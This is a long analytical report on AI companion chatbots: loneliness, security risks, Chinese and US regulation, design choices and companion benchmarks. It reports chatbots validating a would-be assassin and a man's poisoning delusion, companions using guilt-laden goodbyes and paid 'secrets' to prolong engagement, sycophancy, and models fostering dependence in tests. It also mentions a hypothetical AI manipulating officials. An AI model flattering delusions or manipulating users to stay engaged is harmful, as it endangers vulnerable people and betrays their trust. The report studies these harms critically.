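Strengthening existing opinions may be enough for some purposes, though. Russian campaigns often work by aggravating real divisions, and a companion could do this by agreeing with the angriest people on each side. Such a campaign would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial flattery. Researchers could at least look for crude manipulation by regularly asking an app the same political questions, much as De Freitas and colleagues sent the same goodbyes to six companions.

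### Violence and delusions

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed and that he was different from others, according to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*. Chail pleaded guilty to treason, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

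Chail was socially isolated and had long found relationships difficult, so his case fits the theory that a lonely person can become more extreme by talking to a chatbot that always agrees. HSToday calls it a "perfect example". In the exchange about being an assassin, Chail stated his intention and the chatbot, Sarai, approved of it. This is good evidence that Sarai encouraged him, but it does not show that the chatbot gave him the idea or that he would have stayed at home without it.

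HSToday also describes a 56-year-old man in Connecticut who called ChatGPT his best friend. The chatbot agreed that his mother was trying to poison him, and in August 2025 he killed her and himself. He had a history of alcoholism and suicidal behaviour. The article groups this case with a shooting at Florida State University in which the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. Planning help is a different problem, because someone can get it from a chatbot without being emotionally attached to the chatbot.

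*Manipulating Minds*, a 2025 report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer of the American research organisation RAND, examines "AI-induced psychosis" as a security issue. The term is an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during conversations with a chatbot. The leading explanation is a loop in which the user and the chatbot amplify each other's statements. For example, a user might mention a suspicion about a neighbour, the chatbot might call it reasonable, and the user might return with a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts.

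Treyger and colleagues found too little evidence to say how common this is or to confirm that chatbots cause it. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that RAND found 49 cases. Most of those affected had earlier delusions or mental health conditions, though a minority may not have. RAND concludes that ordinary use will probably cause only a limited number of cases, and that these are unlikely to be concentrated among people whose judgement matters to national security.

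RAND is more concerned about deliberate attacks on selected people, whether by an adversary or by a future AI system with harmful aims. In HSToday's hypothetical example, an adversary would cut an intelligence officer off from other people, fill their social media feed with conspiracy theories, add subtle propaganda and encourage increasingly heavy use of a chatbot. The officer need not be lonely beforehand, because the attack itself isolates them.

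Screening for loneliness fails because spies are rare, but their rarity gives much less protection against a targeted attack. A security agency has to find a dozen spies among more than a million people, while an attacker can start with one important officer and study that person's weaknesses. The attacker would still have to influence several parts of the officer's life for weeks or months without anyone noticing. RAND also expects technical, psychological, commercial and strategic obstacles to limit such attacks, and its published findings include no confirmed example.

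RAND's recommendations reflect this uncertainty, and none of them requires anyone to lose a security clearance for being lonely. RAND recommends that doctors ask patients about heavy chatbot use, that developers publish how often their models reinforce delusions, and that the government include such attacks in security exercises. It also recommends teaching people in important positions how chatbots can amplify beliefs.

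Other writers are more alarmed. HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship* calls that relationship the "dominant threat vector of the next decade" in its full title. The article repeats RAND's caution about the evidence but also cites the MIT trial's correlation between heavier ChatGPT use and loneliness. That trial did not examine security risks.

### Military readiness and social cohesion

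Loneliness could also weaken a country without foreign interference. *A Million Miles Away* (2025), an article in the US Air Force magazine *The Mobility Forum*, warns that loneliness and isolation impair vigilance, decision-making and risk assessment. A tired and distracted mechanic could then miss a fault that endangers an aircraft. The US Army's *Improving Offline Relationships Through AI and Technology* adds that social connection affects performance, burnout and whether people stay in the job.

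This claim is more modest than the predictions about espionage, and armed forces can act on it without identifying potential traitors. Stephen Silver, a national security journalist, describes research in which the US Army tested dozens of "social fitness" exercises, from doing small favours to solving problems in groups. The researchers reported less loneliness and greater well-being among participants. To show an effect on readiness, they would also need to track accidents, errors or resignations, ideally after randomly choosing which units did the exercises first. Such a trial could also record chatbot use, since an AI companion might comfort a soldier on a remote base or give them a reason to avoid the rest of the unit.

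Former ambassador David Carden makes a far broader argument in *Loneliness in America is a Foreign Policy Issue*. He writes that about half of Americans feel alone or left out most of the time, and that many also feel they do not matter. In his view, this opens the country to authoritarian rule and threatens its leadership abroad.

His figure for loneliness is much higher than WHO's estimate for high-income countries, probably because the surveys measured it differently. The later steps in the argument are harder to test. People who feel powerless might support an authoritarian leader, but they might also stop voting. Economic decline or political conflict could cause both the powerlessness and the loneliness. Researchers would need to follow the same people's loneliness, trust and political behaviour through several elections, and AI companions haven't been widely used for long enough to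 do that.

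## Laws on emotional dependence: China, New York and California

China, New York and California all have rules for chatbots that people use as companions. China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go furthest. They forbid companies from aiming to replace users' social lives, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had removed customised characters from their main AI apps by that date. New York and California mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when users talk about suicide. None of the three requires companies to measure whether users become lonelier or more isolated.

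### Which chatbots the laws cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Chinese rules, known as the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles. The measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. Customer service, question answering, office work, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

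The addition of the word "sustained" to the final text narrowed the rules considerably. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December covered any product that imitated human traits and interacted emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it reached only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text probably covers an assistant that comforts the same bereaved user every evening, but not one that offers condolences once. The rules do not specify how many conversations make an interaction sustained.

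New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Its exemptions include bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

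| Law | Deciding question | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|
| China | Does the service provide sustained emotional interaction? | Covered if it does, exempt if it only answers questions or helps with work |
| New York | Did the company design it to simulate a relationship in all three ways? | Open to dispute, because the company can argue that it markets the product mainly for efficiency |
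| California | Can it meet social needs and sustain a relationship? | Probably covered, because people do not use it only for exempt purposes |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available in mainland China, so the question there is about products such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. *California Is Cracking Down on 'Companion Chatbots' With This New Law* (Rumage, 2025) describes SB 243 as a law for chatbots like ChatGPT. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims is more cautious and thinks it could affect some chatbots not designed purely for social use. A law that exempted general-purpose assistants would miss most of the companionship use that Kirk and colleagues found in Britain.

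ElliQ, the robot that New York's Office for the Aging gives to older people, appears to fit the state's definition better than ChatGPT does. The robot remembers users, starts personal conversations and is marketed as a companion.

### What China requires of companies

Article 10 of the Chinese rules comes closest to addressing loneliness. It prohibits companies from offering services whose goal is to replace social interaction, control users psychologically or lead them into dependence. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships.

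Both provisions will be hard to enforce. A company's goals appear in its internal documents rather than in its chats, and a chatbot can become flattering without its maker intending it, as GPT-4o did. To prove damage to a user's relationships, a regulator would have to know what that person's social life would have been like without the chatbot. Even the large French trial could estimate only the average effect across its participants.

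Other duties are more specific.

| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Someone registers | Ask for their age and a guardian or emergency contact |
| Someone uses the service continuously | Remind them about the time after every two hours |
| Someone seems overly dependent | Show a prominent notice that AI is generating the replies |
| Someone shows extreme emotion | Reply with calming content and encourage them to seek help |
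| Someone clearly faces suicide, self-harm or a serious financial loss | Intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| Someone asks to leave | Stop promptly and not obstruct them by prolonging the conversation |
| The company closes the service | Tell users in advance if possible |

The duty to let people leave addresses the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps. A chatbot would seem to break this duty if it answered a goodbye by role-playing that it was physically blocking the door. It is less clear whether "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request to end the service or as part of the conversation, since the rule mentions window controls, voice commands and keywords.

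Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and they need a parent's consent to provide other emotional services to children under 14. They must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode in which guardians can see an overview of use, block characters and limit spending. The rules on older people are much looser: companies must guide them towards healthy use, display risks prominently and answer requests for help. Article 6 even encourages companies to develop companionship for older people, so the government evidently sees a benefit as well as a danger.

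Companies must assess the safety of a service when they launch it, when they change it substantially, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They submit the assessment to the provincial internet regulator. App stores must check that companies have completed it, and they can refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

Penalties under other laws apply first. Where those laws have none, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000, if the violation harms someone's life or health. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that the companion apps Xingye and Talkie earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025. The maximum fine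 is less than half the two apps' average daily revenue, so suspension is a much greater threat to their owner, MiniMax.

### Why Chinese companies removed whole features

Tencent acted first, removing the custom characters from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen told users it would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and the rest of its agent feature on 15 July, after which they would be unable to open earlier conversations. Doubao also chose 15 July, citing "product function adjustments", but let users view their data until 15 October. It directed them to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app (Chen, 2026).

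The companies removed more than the rules required. Users had also built tutors and writing aids with these features, and such tools are exempt if they do not provide sustained emotional interaction. Nandu's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) quotes Zhang Linghan, a specialist in AI law, who thinks companies feared mixed uses, such as a user-made study assistant that could gradually become a confidant. Checking every character would be difficult, so closing the whole feature was safer.

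Money probably contributed too. Huxiu's *AI伴侣监管新规生效* (2026) argues that companion features cost a lot to run, earned little and hardly affected how often people returned to Doubao. Maoxiang's monthly iPhone downloads had already fallen from 2.64 million to 610,000 before the rules took effect. On this account, the rules gave companies a reason to drop a product that was already a poor business. The two explanations are compatible, because the cost of checking characters is harder to justify when they bring in little revenue.

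AI companionship continued after the closures, both on these companies' products and elsewhere. Beijing Daily found users discussing how to move their characters' personalities to Maoxiang, Xingye and other specialised apps, which advertised to attract them. Some of those apps press users harder to spend money. After ten exchanges with one Xingye character, the reporter saw a notice about newly recorded secrets, which cost about 4 yuan to unlock. This resembles the fear-of-missing-out tactic that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. If many displaced users chose such apps, the closures may have increased their exposure to engagement optimisation.

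### Duties in New York and California

The American laws ask much less of companies.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is not human | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during long ones | When a reasonable person would be misled, and always for users the company knows are minors |
| Reminder to take a break | None | At least every three hours for known minors |
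| Suicide and self-harm | A procedure for detecting and responding to signs of risk, including referral to crisis services | A procedure for preventing such content, including referral to crisis services, with details published online |
| Regular public reporting | None | Annual reports from July 2027 |
| Who can take a company to court | The state attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation |

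Few people will see the reminders. Character.AI's users averaged 93 minutes a day in 2024, so an average user would not reach China's two-hour mark or the American three-hour mark even if they spent all that time in one sitting. The heaviest users, who are of most concern, could still see the reminders, but these may not change what they do.

In California, the duties companies owe to minors apply only to users they know to be minors, which gives companies little reason to find out users' ages. China avoids this problem by requiring companies to identify minors, which intrudes more on users' privacy. New York requires companies to give all users the same notices.

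In California, a person who wins a case can obtain a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If a company failed to remind a teenager to take a break on 30 evenings, and a court treated each evening as a separate violation, the minimum award would be $30,000. But the teenager would first have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury. This would be very difficult for someone who had gradually become lonelier, since other events could have caused the loneliness.

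### The American picture in 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the New York and California laws, both passed in 2025, as among the first on companion chatbots. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls China's framework the world's first for humanlike AI, but it may be only the first national one.

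Other states followed. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in more than 30 states in 2026, 16 of which were signed into law by the end of July. Ten of the new laws contain specific provisions for minors. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, which led several states to concentrate on children. Virginia did not pass either of its two bills and sent both to JCOTS for study. The commission recommended trying again with rules that target design features and cover extreme harms to users of all ages.

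The California Legislature is also considering SB 300, which would amend the new law's section on notices, self-harm and minors. The new law, SB 243, has the same title, *Companion chatbots*. An Assembly committee passed SB 300 by 12 votes to 1 on 1 July and sent it to the appropriations committee.

There is no equivalent federal law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify users' ages. In August 2026, JCOTS still described the measures in Congress as proposals.

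The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm and protect children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The inquiry could still produce the companies' own evidence about how engagement and harm are related, which independent researchers lack.

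### What each law treats as harm

New York's law mainly addresses deception and suicide. California's law also addresses harm to minors, especially from sexual content. China's rules cover all of these and are the only ones of the three to name emotional dependence and damage to relationships as harms in their own right.

Chinese officials and advisers worry that AI companions displace human contact. An expert who helped to draft ethical standards for AI warned that companions may isolate people by weakening their ability to deal with others in real life, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors, of whom over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The survey cannot show whether AI caused this reluctance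 or whether children who were already shy or unhappy turned to AI.

In the French trial, daily personal conversations with AI increased loneliness, which better supports the Chinese government's concern. But that trial mostly involved general-purpose assistants, and in the British trial a friendlier chatbot did no detectable harm to social health. The evidence therefore does not yet show that removing virtual partners, or making chatbots less affectionate, would reduce loneliness.

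The laws will do little to improve that evidence. China's safety assessments must cover how many people use a service, for how long and at what ages, and how the company handles emergencies and complaints, but they need not cover loneliness, social contacts or time spent with other people. New York requires no regular reports.

California's reports must state how many times a company referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe its procedures. The law allows nothing else in the reports, so they will not include the number of users. If one company made 5,000 referrals and another made 500, the reports would not show whether the first had more distressed users, better detection or just more customers. California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but has no similar requirement for loneliness.

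A company could therefore meet every reporting requirement in China and California while its users became steadily more isolated. A company that made its users less lonely could likewise have no official figures to show it.

### Free speech and adults' choices

In the United States, companies can argue that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write and users' right to read it. Courts generally accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a commercial product, so a notice that a companion is not human is fairly easy to defend. A ban on chatbots flattering users would be much harder to defend, because a regulator would have to judge the content of conversations. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept at that early stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the constitutional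 question open.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed the provision. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that existing law and bargaining with the industry constrained both California's and New York's attempts to regulate emotional addiction.

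Adults may also object that the state has no business deciding whom or what they talk to. China's rules still allow adults to have virtual partners, but companies responded by removing characters that adults had spent months creating. Some users wrote that they were heartbroken, Nandu reports, much as GPT-4o's users did when OpenAI retired the model.

Xin and colleagues reply that the usual argument for free choice assumes a rational user, and that a companion can gradually weaken this rationality. They want protections that work throughout the relationship, including deliberate friction, rather than a single notice at the start. Their argument is stronger for people who are already dependent or in crisis than for ordinary users. Most ordinary users left Jessie, the chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, within a minute or two, even when it used manipulative goodbyes. Rules that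 stop companions from obstructing users who try to leave avoid much of this conflict, because they help adults do what they have already decided to do.

### Privacy and state control

A company has to analyse intimate conversations to spot dependence or despair, and China's rules require it to contact someone in the most serious cases. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom are in immediate danger. If its software detects 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, the company would contact about 10,000 families by mistake, or 11 for every family it was right to contact. Some of those users would have confided in a chatbot because they didn't want their family to know.

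The rules limit contact to cases where the danger is clear, so companies can demand stronger evidence and accept that they will miss more people. Zhang Linghan told Nandu that companies have no numerical standard for deciding when to make contact or for identifying dependence. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules because the special protections depend on age, so a severely depressed 35-year-old gets none of them. Dong and Wang propose taking users' mental state into account, which would direct help better but require companies to collect even more sensitive information.

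China's rules contain privacy protections that the two American laws lack. Users can copy and delete their conversations, and companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive ones. Companies also may not share conversations with others without clear consent unless the law provides otherwise, so the rule limits advertisers' access more than the state's.

The same rules prohibit companions from producing content that opposes the socialist system or departs from "core socialist values". A lonely user who complains to a companion about the government may get a censored reply, and the company must keep logs. Chinese law already imposed political controls on other AI services, and these rules extend them to more intimate conversations. Other countries could adopt the duties on exits and reminders without the political ones.

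### Enforcement so far

Chinese regulators began acting against companion apps before the new rules took effect. In May 2026, officials in Hangzhou had the app EchoMe withdrawn for corrections after Nandu's reporters found that it had sexual content and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. An analyst quoted by Nandu says a campaign in Shanghai removed 14,000 AI characters for breaking the rules. On 20 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, whose targets include AI characters that produce suggestive content, according to Peng (2026), in *AI伴侣乱象调查续*.

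Compliance was patchy in the first days. Beijing Daily tested dozens of characters and found that the labels identifying them as AI were in small grey type that almost blended into the background. Some apps required identity documents, while others still let minors in. Peng found that one app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl.

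The reported actions in China are mainly removals, suspensions and correction orders, and they concern sexual content and children much more than dependence. They give little indication of how regulators will apply the ban on replacing social interaction.

The best-known American cases do not test the new state laws either. The Garcia family and the parents of Adam Raine, the California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, sued under older rules on defective products and negligence, before New York's or California's law took effect. Kentucky has also sued Character.AI, but neither law applies there. California's annual reporting requirement does not begin until 1 July 2027.

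## Design choices that separate supportive from exploitative companions

The makers of a companion chatbot decide what counts as success, how affectionate the chatbot is, how it responds when a user says goodbye, and what happens to users when the chatbot is retired. In experiments, some of these choices changed how long people stayed and how attached they became. There is much less evidence that any of them affects lasting loneliness.

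### Eighteen traits that might do harm

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 traits that could make a companion harmful and examines four closely: a relationship with no natural end, the risk that the company will shut the product down, jealous or needy behaviour, and shows of vulnerability that make users feel protective. Peter Stone, one of the researchers, is chief scientist at Sony AI. In Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions*, Knox calls the traits "points of intervention" because designers can change a trait and test whether harm falls.

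The framework links each trait to possible causes and effects, but every link is a hypothesis. For example, a company might train its model for engagement, the model might learn to sound hurt when users mention their friends, and users might then see their friends less. The team collected traits from reported incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and kept those it found plausibly harmful. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for judging which traits cause harm.

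Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, an app that benefits its users overall could still do harm by making them feel guilty about leaving, because a better design would not make them feel that way. The standard suits a designer choosing between two versions, but a court would find it harder to apply because people can imagine a better version of almost any product.

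### Ten choices compared

In the table, "experimental" means researchers or companies assigned people to different versions, and "observational" means researchers studied users without assigning them to anything. "Argued" means the case rests on reasoning or on tests without human users, though someone may have run a trial.

| Choice | Supportive version | Exploitative version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
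| Measure of success | Whether users' lives improve over months | Minutes, messages and return visits | Experimental for return visits, argued for loneliness |
| Relationship-seeking | Friendly, but does not court the user | Set to whatever level creates the most attachment | Experimental: more attachment, no detectable change in social health |
| Claims to have feelings | Says it is software and does not suffer | Says it was lonely while the user was away | Experimental only as part of a friendly manner or a goodbye |
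| Agreement or challenge | Accepts the feeling, questions the conclusion | Takes the user's side every time | Argued |
| Memory | Recalls plans and friends, and lets users delete what it stores | Uses confidences to time its appeals | Experimental: no detectable change in health over four weeks |
| Reply to a goodbye | One friendly sentence | Guilt, teasing hints or refusal | Experimental: people stay longer |
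| Limits and reminders | Limits that users set for themselves | Rewards for never missing a day | Argued |
| Referral to people | Suggests a particular person and asks later how it went | Presents itself as better than friends | Experimental for rehearsing a difficult conversation, otherwise argued |
| Who pays | A flat fee, or a funder that checks outcomes | Advertisers, or users buying extras in mid-conversation | Argued |
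| Changing or retiring a persona | Notice, a copy of the history and a gradual change | An overnight change, or a threat of loss used to sell an upgrade | Observational |

Most of the experimental results concern time or attachment. A designer who adopted every supportive version could reasonably expect users to leave more easily, but would still have to find out whether they became less lonely.

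### What the company counts and who pays

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic has aimed to train into its general-access Claude models since January 2026. It says that Claude should not try to foster engagement or reliance that is against a person's interest, but it accepts reliance that someone "would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does.

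If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They want Claude to be like a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled. They warn that Claude may fall short. Anthropic's training rewards and internal targets would be stronger evidence of what the company optimises for than these stated aims.

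Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish what people want now from what they want to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit satisfies the craving but not the wish to be free of it. Minutes of use measure only what people want now.

How a company makes money affects which of its users' wishes it has reason to serve. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that companies profit from having more users, longer sessions and more intimate data. That shows a motive, but not what any particular company does. The report also cites a Harvard case study in which Replika's internal research found that heavy users were often struggling with illness, trauma, divorce or job loss. If so, a company that tunes its product to its heaviest users is tuning it to people in trouble, even if it doesn't mean to.

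A flat subscription or public funding weakens the incentive to increase use but, as with ElliQ, does not remove it.

### Warmth, feelings and disagreement

A chatbot's warmth can comfort someone during a conversation without changing how lonely they are in general. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions raised people's sense of being understood by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, but their social health was no better at the end of the month. The Canadian chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than fellow students did but relieved loneliness less.

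Making a chatbot less warm may not reduce reliance much either. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking, for instance, whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. A friendly manner raised it by 2.7 points. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics raised it by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 points in the fourth. Some of that gap is built into the comparison, because people who talk about their problems have more reason to raise them again, but the topic still affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did.

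Knox and colleagues recommend that a companion avoid expressing fear or suffering and reassure users that it feels no distress when offline. They also suggest that it might say it feels calm knowing that the user's other relationships are growing stronger, which is still a claim to have feelings, though for a better purpose. Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies, and a scripted emotion could violate that standard. A companion can encourage someone to see their friends without claiming to feel anything about it.

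Researchers also disagree about how agreeable a companion should be. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* lists validation among the features that designers can keep, because it makes a relationship feel secure. Knox and colleagues worry about "unconditional amiability", where a companion likes the user whatever they do. They fear that people used to this will become less tolerant of friction with others. Unconditional amiability differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot can correct a user's facts and remain endlessly pleasant.

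The two positions are compatible if the companion validates the user's feelings without endorsing every conclusion the user draws from them. Suppose a user is furious that their sister forgot their birthday. The companion can acknowledge that this hurts, then ask what else was happening in the sister's life that week. A chatbot that calls the sister selfish will probably get a better rating that evening, but it may make the user's next phone call with her harder.

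### Why memory mattered less than expected

Giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations made no detectable difference to users' health in the British trial. Memory may still make a companion better company. Sessions lasted only 5 to 10 minutes, four weeks may be too short for shared history to matter, and a health questionnaire may miss some effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that personalisation will deepen attachment and so make guilt appeals more effective. Researchers could test this by sending the same goodbye from a chatbot with a memory and one without.

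Memory can also help a company notice when someone's reliance on a companion is becoming unhealthy. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They looked for signs that reliance had become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's independence. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories but only 9.8% of the users' messages. Software that checks each message separately could easily miss a pattern that builds up over weeks.

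Visible harm, such as distress arising from the relationship, appeared in 12 of the histories (10.5%), while 72 showed signs of overreliance. An app that intervened at every sign would therefore have interrupted at least 60 people whose chats showed no harm, though some of them may have been suffering without mentioning it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses, which are stronger for recurring and compounding signs than for a single affectionate message.

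### What companion benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give chatbots standard prompts and grade the replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) started from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT. The researchers identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 prompts that displayed them. Another model then graded each reply for traits that reinforce companionship, such as flattery and human-like claims, and for traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human support.

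Kaffee and colleagues tested four models in mid-2025, and all four reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship. But Claude and Google's Gemma 3 set the fewest boundaries when users described loneliness, grief or mental health problems. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. The strength of this pattern varied by model, since OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries than Claude with vulnerable users.

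Whether more boundaries are better is also debatable. INTIMA credits a reply for pointing to professional help. Askell and Carlsmith argue that a rule of always recommending it, even when this does not help the person, could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. A grieving user who wants to talk about their father may not want a list of therapists. Deciding between these views would require following users after each kind of reply.

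The original INTIMA test used one AI judge to grade a single reply per prompt, each in isolation. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's categories with three judges, and all three grades differed in only about 1.6% of cases. Agreement between judges makes the grades more consistent, but it doesn't show that high-scoring companions benefit their users. *CompanionBench* (2026), an interactive test in Chinese and English, aims to separate substance from warmth, including whether a companion affirms and challenges users at the right times.

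The broadest recent test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to play teenage and adult users in conversations of up to six turns with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the section on emotional dependence, the models showed desirable behaviours in 62.8% of conversations but avoided harmful ones in only 35.0%. They avoided using pet names in 13.3% and avoided inviting the user to continue or return in 1.7%.

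Each behaviour had three scenarios, two age groups and ten models, so 1.7% is one conversation in 60. A result that extreme may reflect the criterion as much as the chatbots, since an ordinary offer of further help might count as an invitation to continue. The simulated users also had instructions to push the chatbot towards failure, and reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in everyday use.

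Differences between models are more informative, because all ten faced the same scenarios. Across the benchmark's tests on social relationships, the worst model avoided harmful behaviour in 17.3% of conversations and the best in 83.3%. Companies can evidently do much better than the average with existing technology. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at avoiding behaviour that builds dependence, but it did so in only 59.7% of conversations, well short of what Anthropic's constitution describes.

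Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that models were more likely to claim thoughts or feelings about teenage users than about adults. With 30 conversations per age group, the 10-percentage-point difference amounts to about three conversations, so the finding needs a larger test.

### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

New York and California require AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human, in the belief that this makes attachment less likely. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that this works in an opinion paper, summarised in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. One user of ElliQ, a robot that regularly gives such reminders,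 was still fairly sure that it loved her.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that reminding people a chatbot is not human could backfire. People may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or gossip, and confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment. It might also hurt someone whose only source of comfort is the chatbot. At worst, the researchers fear, a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message. That single case shows that the danger is conceivable, but not how often a reminder would cause it.

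*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes contrary evidence on confiding. In an experiment, people revealed more about themselves, and felt more supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. A reminder might therefore reduce disclosure. But people who are told at the outset what they are talking to differ from people who have chosen an AI companion and are reminded every three hours that it is an AI. Neither the opinion paper nor the experiment tested repeated reminders on attached users.

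A truthful reminder can also appear beside harmful advice, so a regulator who checks only for the reminder would miss the advice. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained about their sister, and Gemini 3.7 Flash acknowledged that it lacked human empathy. When the user pressed it, the model still called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

Laestadius wants research on when companies should send or pause reminders that a chatbot is not human, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that the pair also want to identify the best wording. A company could randomly assign users to get a reminder only at the start, one every three hours, or one that the app postpones during a crisis. Reminders to take a break need a separate test because they concern time rather than what the chatbot is.

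### Changing or retiring a companion

Companies can unintentionally hurt attached users when they update a model. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* examines Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play, and from before and after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Both changes drew complaints, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as if their companion's whole personality had gone. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who had written about the chatbot as an attachment figure. The evidence is observational and comes from people who chose to write about their loss.

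Knox and colleagues recommend that companies publish a plan at launch for what happens if the service closes. The plan might include insurance to keep the servers running, a promise to release the code, or a transfer to another organisation. They also suggest that companions could become more independent over time or reach a natural farewell, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets did when they found a partner and left. But a companion that leaves on its own could cause the grief that a planned farewell is meant to prevent. It seems safer to let users choose when to end the relationship and to make ending it easy.

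Retiring a dangerous model gradually exposes users to it for longer. OpenAI reportedly retired GPT-4o partly for safety reasons, so every extra month of notice would have prolonged the risk. A company could immediately stop new users from choosing such a model, fix its most dangerous behaviour, and give existing users a shorter transition.

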